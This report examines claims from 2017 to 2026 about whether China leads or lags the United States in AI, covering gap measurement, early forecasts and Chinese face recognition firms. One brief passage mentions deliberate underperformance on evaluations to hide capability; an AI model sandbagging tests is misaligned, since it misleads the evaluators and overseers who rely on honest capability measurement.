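# Claims that China leads or lags the United States in AI: what was said from 2017 to 2026 and what held up

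## What it means for a country to lead in AI, and how such a claim can be checked

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since 2017 officials, executives, researchers and journalists have argued over which country is ahead. Their answers have varied widely. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a security conference that China would catch up by 2020 and that "by 2025, they will be better than us", according to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). Yet before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, some in the United States assumed that China could imitate but not innovate, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). On 1 May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards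 and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the leading American models. Eleven weeks later, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. On 27 November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months.

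Some of that movement was real, since companies in both countries kept releasing new models. But much of it came from people using "ahead" to mean different things.

### Four meanings of "ahead"

People who say a country leads in AI often mean that it leads in *inputs*: money, chips, trained researchers, data and electricity. American firms spent an estimated $490 billion on AI in 2025, according to JPMorganChase, which calls hardware the clearest American advantage and says China leads in energy. So either country can be said to lead, depending on which input is compared.

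A second group of claims rests on *research output*, chiefly papers and patents. These are easy to count, but the country that publishes the most papers may not be the one whose papers are cited most.

A country can also lead in *products in use* with models that are merely good enough, if its factories, hospitals and phone users adopt them. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, the analyst Kyle Chan described this as China's actual aim. He said Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and are not trying to build a machine with general human-level intelligence. He also said China's top models trailed America's by several months or more, which is consistent with that aim.

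The last meaning is the *capability of the best model*, or what the strongest system in each country can do. Most claims since 2023 concern this. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States.

An invented example shows how a country can lead in some of these senses and trail in others. Arland spends $60 billion a year on AI and Belland $40 billion. Arland's universities publish 9,000 papers to Belland's 6,000, and 300 million people in Arland use AI products every week, against 100 million in Belland. But Arland spreads its money over forty companies, each of which trains a middling model. Belland's money goes to two companies, which buy most of the country's chips and train one very large model each. On a test of 100 hard tasks, Belland's best model solves 70 and Arland's best solves 55. Arland leads on inputs,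 research output and products in use but trails on capability, so either country can truthfully claim to be ahead.

An analyst who saw only Arland's budget and papers would probably guess that it also had the better model. Budgets and papers are *proxy indicators*, countable things that stand in for a capability nobody has measured directly. Forecasters in 2017 had few other measures, and the combined scale on which Epoch AI now ranks models has data only from January 2023. Arland's extra money may lead to better models in a few years, so proxies probably deserve more weight in a forecast than in a description of the present.

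JPMorganChase tries to reach a single verdict from seven dimensions, ranging from hardware to military use. It concludes that the United States has a meaningful overall lead that is narrower and more fragile than people generally think. The bank acknowledges that its scorecard rests on qualitative judgement. Any such total depends on how each dimension is weighted, and in a close contest the weights decide who leads. Someone who cares mostly about products in use, for example, will rank Arland first. The US government keeps the questions separate, at least on paper. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists the capabilities of American and rival systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition as separate subjects for CAISI to assess.

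### The technology behind the claims

Nearly all the recent arguments are about *large language models*, which are programs that have learned from an enormous body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. By predicting repeatedly, such a model can write an answer, a computer program or a series of commands to other software. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, the billions or even trillions of numbers that training adjusts little by little. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model can stop being one simply because better models have come out.

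*Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in single arithmetic operations. It depends on how many chips a company has and how good they are. Compute is an input, and it is only loosely linked to capability when models from different dates are compared. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of that, yet its March 2025 version scores clearly higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's scale, because methods improved in the two years between them. Among models of the same date, compute tracks capability more closely, which is why the United States has tried to limit China's supply. Its *export controls*, in force since October 2022 and later revised, restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

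A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score models and compare them. CAISI likens the models to students and the tasks to exam questions: when many students answer the same questions, an examiner can work out both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Which country's models come out ahead can depend on the skill tested. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what a visitor to a web page sees. Axios relied heavily on that result when it argued that the American lead had ended. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the results of a hacking test in which models had to attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average,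 and the best American models got to between 28 and 29.

A low test score also shows only that a model did not do the tasks under those conditions, not that it couldn't. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that researchers do not know how to put an upper bound on what a model can do, and that a developer may make a model underperform on purpose. Deliberate underperformance is a real worry between rival countries.

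An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American frontier models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through a company's service. This makes it easy to confuse a lead among open models with an overall lead. People can support either side by quoting only part of an assessment such as CAISI (2026), which judged that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release and that it lagged behind the American frontier.

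*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Axios reported that the American company Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. How a model got its score makes no difference to a claim about today's capability, but it may matter a lot to a forecast, because a developer that depends on copying the leader will find it hard to pass the leader.

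### Measuring the gap in months

A claim that China is some number of months behind can refer to either of two gaps, which the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The *backward-looking gap* is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The *forward-looking gap* is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Published figures usually give the backward-looking gap, since measuring it requires no forecast.

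Suppose that two countries' best models score as follows on some common scale:

| Date | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 100 | 90 |
| January 2025 | 110 | 100 |
| January 2026 | 130 | 110 |

In January 2025 the follower has 100 points, the score the leader had in January 2024, so the backward-looking gap is 12 months. During 2025 the leader gains 20 points, up from 10 the year before, while the follower again gains 10. In January 2026 the follower has 110 points, the score the leader had in January 2025, so the backward-looking gap is still 12 months even though the leader has sped up.

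The forward-looking gap is now 24 months, because the follower is 20 points short of the leader's 130 and, at 10 points a year, will not get there until January 2028. The backward-looking gap is those 20 points divided by the pace at which the leader covered them (20 points a year, so one year), while the forward-looking gap is the same 20 points divided by the pace at which the follower will cover them (10 points a year, so two years). The two gaps are equal only if the paces are. If the follower also speeds up to 20 points a year, its forward-looking gap drops back to 12 months, but analysts disagree about whether this kind of speedup is possible. Real estimates also differ in this way. For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated a gap of about five months looking back and roughly nine to eleven looking forward.

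A forward-looking gap can be checked later, because it predicts what the backward-looking gap will be when the follower reaches the leader's current score. If the follower reaches 130 points in January 2028, anybody can look up when the leader did and find that it was 24 months earlier, in January 2026.

The percentage gap between two scores can change while the gap in months stays the same. In the table, the follower is 9 percent below the leader in January 2025 and 15 percent below a year later, but the backward-looking gap is the same on both dates. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If every score were 1,000 points higher, the follower would be less than 2 percent behind in January 2026, and the gap in months would not change. The 3 percent in China Daily and the eight months from CAISI therefore measure different things, and converting one into the other requires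 knowing the scale and how fast each side was moving along it.

The size of a lead also depends on which date is counted for each model. Most comparisons use the public release, but companies have their models earlier. Anthropic's staff could use a version of its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it on 7 April, as scaling01 notes. Counting from the earlier date would add six weeks to the American lead, unless Chinese companies also hold back finished models for that long.

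### Checking a claim

Checking a claim about which country leads requires knowing whether the speaker named a measure and a date, what had happened by that date, and whether it happened for the reason the speaker gave.

An exchange from June 2026 shows how hard such claims can be to check. A user of the social network X asked when a Chinese model would reach the level of Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model. Elon Musk answered that it would probably be the first quarter of 2027, and Tang Jie of Zhipu replied that it "won't take that long". The fullest account is 华尔街见闻's *网友提问“中国大模型何时达到Fable级别？* (2026), from a Chinese financial news service. Tang only implied a date, which the headline of Shen (2026), *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*, made explicit. The measure is less clear than the date. Musk added that matching Fable 5 on benchmarks would be easier than matching it in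 real usefulness, so by the end of March 2027 his forecast could turn out right about benchmarks and wrong about usefulness.

Once the date has passed, a prediction can receive one of four verdicts. Suppose an analyst predicts in 2026 that Arland's best model will outscore Belland's by 2030, because Arland has more users and therefore more data. If that happens, and the data made the difference, the analyst was *right*. If it happens because Arland's government pooled the chips of all forty companies, the analyst was *right for the wrong reason*. The distinction matters because someone who credits the data will go on to predict success for every country with a lot of users. Telling these two verdicts apart is the hardest step, since nobody can rerun the four years without the pooled chips, and it often requires judging which explanation better fits the other evidence.

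If Belland still has the better model in 2030, the analyst was wrong, even if Arland pulls ahead in 2033. Without this rule, no forecast of overtaking could ever be proved wrong.

The remaining verdict is *too vague to judge*, and it applies to many claims about AI. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes a scholar who calls the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". That may be true, but no measurement could disprove it. Words like "may" and "up to" also make claims hard to disprove. A warning that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind fits any gap from nothing to nine months. By contrast, State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts, among other things, that a Chinese lab will overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major public leaderboard such as LMArena or Artificial Analysis. Readers could disagree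 about which leaderboards are major, but with a deadline they could look up the answer.

Warnings are harder to check because people usually issue them to prevent what they predict. If someone in Belland warns that "Arland will overtake us unless we act", the prediction covers only the case in which Belland does nothing. If Belland acts and keeps its lead, the outcome alone does not show whether the warning was sound or needless. The warning counts as wrong only if Belland did nothing and kept its lead anyway.

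## 2016 to 2018: the forecast that China would overtake

The forecast that China would overtake the United States in AI took hold in 2017, a year after a computer program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Go is an ancient Chinese game with more possible positions than atoms in the known universe, so no computer can win by checking every line of play. The program, AlphaGo, was built by Google's London subsidiary DeepMind and beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. More than 280 million people in China watched, according to Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who once ran Google's China business. In May 2017 DeepMind brought AlphaGo to the Chinese town of Wuzhen, where it won all three games against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world.

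### AlphaGo as a "Sputnik moment"

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 had alarmed Americans and led their government to found NASA and spend more on science teaching. Lee thought AlphaGo had a milder version of that effect in China. Two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI likewise said that the games had spurred politicians to invest, according to an article carried by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank (CNAS, 2017).

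Accounts differ on when China's "Sputnik moment" came. Lee dated the start of China's AI fever to March 2016, while the Star Tribune, reviewing the book, dated the Sputnik moment to 27 May 2017, the day Ke lost. According to the Belfer Center, President Xi Jinping reacted personally to the Go champion's defeat and set the national targets.

The May 2017 match probably came too late to have prompted the AI plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the plan only six weeks later, on 8 July, and a long document that needed agreement across a large bureaucracy probably took longer than that to write. The plan also listed AI programs that the government already had under way. The 2016 match fits the dates better, and I think it sped up a policy that was already coming.

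The belief that China was close behind is also older than the plan. The New York Times article *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?* (Mozur and Markoff, 27 May 2017) said that experts widely considered China only a step behind the United States.

### The State Council plan

The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. These are its main targets, as worded in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017):

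| Year | China's standing in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and application "in step with globally advanced levels" | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | "Some technologies and applications" at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels, with China the world's primary AI innovation center | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB |

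The 2020 target for the core industry required tenfold growth in three years, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. The 2025 target for China's standing was much easier. It covered only "some" technologies, and the State Council claimed elsewhere in its plan that China already led the world in voice and visual recognition, so by its own account China had met that part of the target eight years early. The State Council also admitted that China lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and had far too few top researchers.

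The plan's translators disagreed about how important it was. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a wish list for Santa with little about how to fulfil it, but he expected considerable resources to follow. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought that private companies would put China among the leaders in several applications by 2030 with or without a government plan. Elsa Kania made the strongest claim, that China might lead the world in AI and potentially surpass the United States.

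### What Eric Schmidt forecast

When Schmidt gave the dates 2020 and 2025 at a CNAS conference on 1 November 2017, he was summarizing the State Council plan. The full transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that he introduced the dates by saying he had read China's strategy, and that he attributed them to the Chinese government immediately afterwards. He also gave a third date, 2030, by which China would dominate the AI industries. His summary was fair for 2020, but for 2025 it turned a lead in some technologies into a lead in AI as a whole.

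Schmidt gave his own forecast later, when an audience member asked how likely the United States was to remain a dominant AI player in five years. He assumed that the American lead would continue over that period but that China would catch up extremely quickly, so that the two would "possibly" be at the same level by the end of it. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. The questioner chose the five-year period, so it was not Schmidt's estimate of how long the lead would last. Still, under his forecast China would draw level in late 2022 at the earliest, about two years after the State Council's target.

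The press mostly reported the faster timetable. Defense One's headline presented 2025 as Schmidt's prediction, though the article also quoted the line about a continuing American lead. Military.com's *Google Exec* reported that Schmidt expected China to move ahead in seven years unless America changed its mindset, then quoted him attributing the dates to the Chinese government. Galeon's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* mentioned the five-year lead, though its title suggests otherwise. The US Defense Department's own reporter, Garamone (2017), was more careful, writing of *America in Danger of Losing Lead in AI*. Even at the event, one questioner told Schmidt he had said that China would be *ahead* by 2020, and Schmidt did not correct this.

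The plan itself was treated similarly. By December, a commentary on the CNAS site, *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), had claimed that China announced it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025.

### Why a target is not a forecast

A government's target is some evidence about the future because it states what the government wants and intends to work for. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the government hits its targets. It may aim high to motivate provinces and companies, or low to be sure of announcing success. China has tended to exceed the targets in its clean-energy plans, according to the political scientist Jeremy Wallace in DigiChina's *Forum*. Anyone who wanted to use the AI plan as a forecast needed to know how the targets in Chinese technology plans had compared with the results.

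Schmidt instead pointed out that China's top computer scientists had all turned up at Wuzhen and that Chinese programmers won many of the top places in coding contests. These were reasons to take China seriously, but they don't support any particular date for China overtaking the United States.

By setting a target, the plan probably also made Chinese progress somewhat more likely, mainly in adoption. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee said that he knew of no State Council money attached to the plan, but that Chinese banks became more willing to buy AI software once they had read it.

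In the United States, the forecast was useful to people seeking changes in government policy. Schmidt wanted a national AI strategy, more money for basic research and looser immigration rules, and he later argued for them as chair of a national commission. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, agreed about the strategy. *Our Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’ Is Now* (Clark, 2017) reported both men's views. Within about eighteen months, China and the United States were each said to have had a Sputnik moment because of the other.

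Some claims made in private were stronger. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The New Yorker reported this account, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the news site Transformer.

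### Kai-Fu Lee's argument

Lee supplied what the target lacked, an explanation of why China would gain. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Deep learning is the only true breakthrough in AI's sixty-year history, and there is no sign of another.
2. With the basic method known, the advantage passes from those who discover methods to those who apply them.
3. Applying them takes many competent engineers, hard-driving entrepreneurs and, above all, data.
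4. China has more of these than the United States.
5. So China will catch up, and may pass the United States.

*Deep learning* means training a program with many layers of simple calculations to find patterns in large amounts of data. Lee described each system as working in a single domain, so one that played Go could not approve loans. Lee's *The Four Waves of A.I.* (2018) compared the situation to the period when people had electricity and were finding uses for it.

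Lee granted that the United States had ten times as many "super experts" as China, and thought there were perhaps a thousand in the world. But he believed that China had more of the next hundred thousand engineers, and many more of the next million. These engineers could build AI products even if they could not reinvent the field. He also argued that China's entrepreneurs had survived a brutal home market in which rivals wanted everyone else to lose.

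Lee estimated that Chinese companies had three to four times as many users, and three to four times as much information about each, since people in China paid, shopped and rented bicycles by phone. He rounded the product to a tenfold advantage in data. The first factor is doubtful. Lee acknowledged in an interview with IEEE Spectrum that Google probably had more users than the Chinese company Tencent because it operated internationally. He replied that data from people who share a language and habits might be more useful. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies had more data.

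Lee also had a stake in the answer, since his firm invested almost exclusively in China and AI was its largest area. But he claimed less than the title of his book suggests. He told Fortune (2018) that the contest was over who could "implement faster and better not who can invent better". He also told Fareed Zakaria, in an interview excerpted in *Kai-Fu Lee* (2018), that the United States was ahead in research and would stay ahead.

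### The transformer and the missing breakthrough

Every step of Lee's argument after the first depends on there being no new breakthrough. At the Council on Foreign Relations he called this a premise that "may very well be wrong", and said the United States would probably lead if something dramatically better came along. He thought another breakthrough within ten years was possible but could not say how likely it was.

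It had arguably already happened in June 2017, a month before the State Council released its plan, when Google researchers published the *transformer*, a new design for deep-learning systems. To interpret a word, a transformer calculates how much each of the other words in the passage bears on it. It can do this for all the words in a training text at once, whereas the leading earlier systems read them one after another. That made it practical to train much larger models on much more text, using many chips in parallel. OpenAI built its GPT models on this design, releasing the first in June 2018 and ChatGPT in November 2022.

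Transformers passed the test Lee had set, which was whether a new technology made some kind of learning dramatically better. They are still deep learning, so his premise survived in a narrow sense. But they removed the limit to a single domain, because one language model could translate, write programs and answer questions about law. These models also learned mainly from ordinary text, so records of what people bought or where they cycled gave a developer much less of an advantage than Lee had assumed. Very able researchers and large numbers of chips mattered more than he had allowed.

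Lee was therefore wrong mostly about whether there would be a new breakthrough. His forecast that America would lead if there was one held up well.

### How the dated claims turned out

China probably missed the State Council's target of drawing level in "overall" AI technology by 2020, if that includes language models. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), many in the Communist Party believed between 2020 and 2022 that China had largely caught up, or even moved ahead, in key areas of AI, partly because of its success in face recognition. ChatGPT then showed that China had fallen behind, but there were signs of this as early as 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

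Schmidt forecast that the United States would lead in AI until late 2022, and that China might then draw level. He was right that the lead would last five years and that China would not pass the United States in that time. ChatGPT, released in the month the five years ended, showed that the countries were not level. Because he forecast parity only as a possibility, that part of the forecast was not plainly wrong. But he did not foresee where the lead would come from. He named Google, Facebook and China's Baidu as the three leading companies and left out OpenAI.

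The claim that China would be better than the United States at AI by 2025 was wrong about the best models. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model through the end of that year was American. But that claim was Schmidt's paraphrase, and neither his own forecast nor the State Council's target proved wrong. China met the State Council's target of leading in some technologies, though that target was easy to meet.

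Lee forecast that China would move ahead in implementation but set no deadline. In 2018 he thought this was arguably true already, citing the market value of Chinese companies in fields such as speech recognition and drones. The forecast is too vague to judge as a whole because there is no agreed measure of implementation. Parts of it may hold. According to VentureBeat, Lee later argued that China leads in affordable humanoid robots.

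It is too early to judge whether China will be the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030, and people will probably disagree then about what "primary" means. The industry-size targets are easier to check, but they don't compare China with any other country, so China could meet all of them and still trail the United States.

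## Face recognition companies as evidence of Chinese leadership

People who argued around 2018 that China was already ahead in using AI could point to face recognition, an example that was hard to dispute. Chinese companies made some of the world's most accurate face recognition software and sold a great deal of it. The best known were SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk, young companies that the Chinese press called the "four little dragons" of AI, and Hikvision, an older and much larger maker of security cameras.

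### Why the companies stood out

SenseTime's valuation tripled in less than a year. Investors valued it at $1.5 billion in July 2017, according to Feldman (2018), in *Chinese Company Has Become the Worlds Most Valuable AI Startup*. Fortune's *This Chinese Facial Recognition Surveillance Company Is Now the World’s Most Valuable* (2018) reported that by April 2018 the online retailer Alibaba and others had invested another $600 million at a valuation of more than $3 billion, making SenseTime the world's most valuable AI startup. Seven weeks later its valuation was above $4.5 billion, according to Fortune's *The World’s Biggest AI Startup Raises $1.2 Billion in Mere Months* (2018). Megvii raised $460 million in 2017. Hikvision, which had traded in Shenzhen since 2010, was worth tens of billions of dollars.

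Commentators soon treated SenseTime as a sign of China's wider strength in AI. The World Economic Forum's *China is now home to the world's most valuable AI start-up* (2018) mentioned the company alongside China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The Belfer Center, in an essay from around 2020, cited SenseTime's valuation and Chinese results on face recognition tests when it called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in AI. But SenseTime's valuation reflected what investors expected to earn, partly from Chinese police budgets, which have little to do with how good China is at AI in general.

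The technical record was better evidence. The South China Morning Post reported in *The world's most valuable AI startup helps China spy on its citizens* that SenseTime grew out of a university research group, employed 150 people with doctorates and had published more papers at top AI conferences than Facebook or Google. In 2016 Hikvision and a team from SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong each won categories of ImageNet, the leading image recognition contest. But such results can be hard to assign to a country. Chinese researchers designed the 2015 winner, a network called ResNet, at a Microsoft laboratory in Beijing.

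### What the face recognition tests measured

The most quoted result came from NIST, the US standards agency. In November 2018 Yitu took the top two places on a NIST leaderboard, SenseTime took third and fourth, the Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology (SIAT) took fifth, and Megvii took eighth, according to TechNode's *全球权威人脸识别竞赛成绩公布,中国人工智能算法继续领跑世界* (2018). China Daily's *Chinese AI teams win big in global facial recognition competition* (2018), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, announced a sweep of the top five. This was accurate, but the five places belonged to only three organizations because a developer could enter several algorithms. Yitu had already come first in four categories of an earlier round, according to Biometric Update's *Yitu Technology ranks first in NIST global facial recognition benchmark test*.

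But NIST ran more than one test. In *one-to-one* tests, the software decides whether two photos show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. In *one-to-many* tests, it searches a database for the person in a photo. The leaderboard was probably for the one-to-one test, because its order does not match the one-to-many results NIST published the same month. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports those results for 127 algorithms, tested on 26.6 million portrait photos, mostly mugshots, and on smaller sets of lower-quality images.

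The leading country depended on how the software was used. A detective who will look through a list of candidates anyway mainly wants the right person at the top. Microsoft's best algorithm did this most accurately, failing in 0.45 percent of searches among 12 million people. A system that scans crowds has to avoid false alarms, so it should return a name only when the match is very strong. When NIST allowed one false alarm per thousand searches for people who were not in the database, SIAT's algorithm missed 10.7 percent of those who were in it, Yitu's missed 12.4 percent, and Microsoft's missed 15.8 percent.

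Microsoft's algorithm also did better when the photos were old. In searches with pictures taken 18 years after the originals, it failed 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent for Yitu's and 11.1 percent for Megvii's. The Japanese company NEC also announced a first place in the 2018 tests, according to Identity Week's *NEC face recognition technology ranks first in NIST test*. NEC probably earned it with an algorithm it submitted too late for the November publication.

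China therefore had several of the best developers in the world, more than any other country on the leaderboard, but it did not have a clear lead on every measure. The tests covered only developers who chose to enter, and Grother and colleagues noted that a number of companies with face recognition products and most academic groups did not.

### Police contracts and government photos

The usual explanation for China's success was data. SenseTime claimed in 2018 to work with 40 city authorities, and Fortune reported that police footage was an important source of its training material. The company was developing a system called Viper that would analyse up to 100,000 live camera feeds at once, and planned at least five supercomputers to run it and other services. Jim Breyer, an American venture capitalist with an indirect stake in SenseTime, thought differences in privacy gave China an advantage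 in this field.

The Belfer Center went further, claiming that the Communist Party had given the top four face recognition companies access to a database of more than 1.4 billion citizen photos. It also quoted an investor's estimate that Chinese companies had a million times more images than American ones. That estimate is hard to believe. A millionth of 1.4 billion is 1,400 photos, far too few to train a competitive system. Even if the Chinese total was many times larger because it included frames from street cameras, the ratio doesn't fit Microsoft's results. Chinese companies may well have had far more images, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

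Economists have measured whether access to police data led Chinese companies to produce more software, a narrower question than whether China leads in AI. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A company could use such images to train software for the police, then adapt that software into a product that tracks shoppers around a store.

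The economists compared only companies that had police contracts, because a contract brings money, reputation and political connections as well as data, and a comparison with companies that had no contracts would mix these effects. They called a contract *data-rich* if the police agency was in an area with more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and *data-scarce* otherwise. They counted each company's new software products before and after its first contract and checked whether the increase was larger for data-rich contracts.

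Three years after the contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 7.7 additional commercial products, compared with about 5.8 for companies with data-scarce contracts. The difference of 1.9 products equals 20.2 percent of what companies had produced before their contracts. Its standard error is 0.55, so the true figure probably lies between about 0.8 and 2.9. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more products for government customers, so the commercial gain did not come from neglecting government work.

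The main worry is that better companies won the data-rich contracts. These companies were older and better funded, and had already produced more software. But their output had not been growing faster before the contract, and the estimate barely changed when the economists adjusted for the companies' earlier strength or left out Beijing and Shanghai. I find the effect fairly convincing. The estimate of 1.9 products may understate the total contribution of police data, since data-scarce contracts presumably came with some data too.

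The study covered only Chinese companies, so it can't show that data put China ahead of the United States. It also counts registered products, and a company can release many products without having the most accurate software. In a summary for VoxChina, a site that presents research on China's economy, the economists generalized from this evidence to China's "AI leadership" as a whole. That conclusion holds only if other kinds of AI also depend on data that the state controls, which may well be true of medical AI but is mostly not true of language models.

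### What became of the companies

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and Hikvision on its Entity List for their alleged part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. This meant American companies needed a licence to sell them US technology, including chips. CloudWalk joined the list in 2020. In December 2021, a week before SenseTime was due to start trading in Hong Kong, the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it. SenseTime postponed the listing and went public on 30 December at HK$3.85 a share.

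The other startups had more trouble going public, and none of the four has kept the standing it had in 2018. The later figures in this table, except for the details about Hikvision, come from JRJ's *谁还记得AI四小龙？* (2026), a Chinese retrospective whose title means "Who still remembers the four little dragons of AI?"

| Company | Share offering | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | Hong Kong, December 2021 | Worth HK$48.6 billion in October 2026 |
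| CloudWalk | Shanghai, May 2022 | A loss every year since 2017; 327 staff in 2025; market value down nearly 80 percent from its peak |
| Megvii | Tried Hong Kong, then Shanghai; withdrew in 2024 | All three founders gone; far fewer staff |
| Yitu | Shanghai review ended in July 2021; Hong Kong plan came to nothing | More than 70 percent of staff laid off; medical business largely halted |
| Hikvision | Shenzhen, 2010 | Remained profitable after the blacklisting |

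The companies' losses began before the American sanctions, though the sanctions surely did some damage. Yitu lost more than 7.2 billion RMB between 2017 and the middle of 2020, and most of that period came before it was blacklisted. Hikvision was on the same list but stayed profitable because it sold cameras in huge numbers.

JRJ puts more weight on the startups' business model. Police forces, banks and hospitals wanted custom systems, so for each contract engineers had to work at the customer's site and adjust the software until it passed inspection. Labour at times cost more than 70 percent of revenue. Most software companies spend less per customer as sales grow, but these companies had to hire more people for each new contract. Government customers also paid slowly. Even in August 2026, 46.3 percent of what SenseTime was owed (3.26 billion RMB) was more than three years old, according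 to Caixin's *商汤上半年营收扭亏 三年以上应收账款占比近五成* (2026).

SenseTime has recovered the most, largely by shifting its business from computer vision to generative AI. In August 2026 SenseTime (2026) announced what it called its first-ever profit, 620 million RMB for the first half of the year. (In 2018 Fortune reported that the company became profitable in 2017, so the two statements must use different definitions of profit.) Generative AI, which includes language models and the computing power to run them, brought in almost 80 percent of revenue. Computer vision brought in 17.1 percent, according to TMTPost's *商汤的6亿利润，从哪来？*, a Chinese analysis of where the profit came from.

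Most of SenseTime's profit came from investments. The company booked 1.25 billion RMB in unrealized gains on its financial assets and 521 million RMB from selling subsidiaries. By its own adjusted measure, which excludes the unrealized gains among other items, it lost about 390 million RMB, two thirds less than the year before. It had also cut its staff from 6,113 at the end of 2021 to 2,472 at the end of 2025. Sales growth then sped up. SenseTime (2026) reported that revenue rose 30.4 percent in the first nine months of 2026 and that generative AI revenue more than doubled in the third quarter.

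Investors remain cautious. By August 2026 SenseTime's market value had fallen HK$270 billion, or more than 80 percent, from its high, according to Sina's *AI视觉龙头商汤-W市值蒸发2700亿港元、较高点下滑八成* (2026). The October figure of HK$48.6 billion, about $6.2 billion, is still more than the company was worth in May 2018, but it has raised a lot of money since then. Zhipu, one of the newer language-model companies, was worth five times as much.

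The companies kept much of their technical strength in face recognition. Megvii, for example, appeared among the top developers in a later NIST one-to-one test, according to ID Tech Wire's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST’s Latest FRTE Report*. But the companies failed to turn that strength into a good business or a lead in the kind of AI that came next.

### Why the lead did not carry over

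Developers train a face recognition system on photos labelled by person, so that it learns to convert each face into a short list of numbers, called a template. Templates should be similar for photos of the same person and different for photos of different people, so the system only has to compare them to recognize somebody. This works very well for faces, but templates don't help a program answer a legal question or fix a bug.

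The data was similarly specialized. Labelled photos of faces are valuable for training face recognition systems because each label gives the right answer. Language models learn from ordinary text, which needs no such labels, so a billion identity photos are almost no help in training one.

Grother and colleagues attributed the large gains in accuracy since 2013 to developers replacing their old algorithms with *convolutional neural networks*, a type of deep learning suited to images. Researchers had published the main designs, including ResNet, and at least 28 developers now beat the best algorithm of 2013. A company could therefore reach the top by applying a known method with good data and skilled engineers. Kai-Fu Lee expected China to do well under these conditions.

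Face recognition also required little computing power by later standards. As a rough illustration, a common version of ResNet needs about 8 billion operations to process a photo and about three times as many to train on it. Training on 100 million photos 20 times each would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training GPT-4 took roughly 400,000 times as many. A country could therefore lead in face recognition without the chips that frontier language models require, or the experience of running thousands of them together for months.

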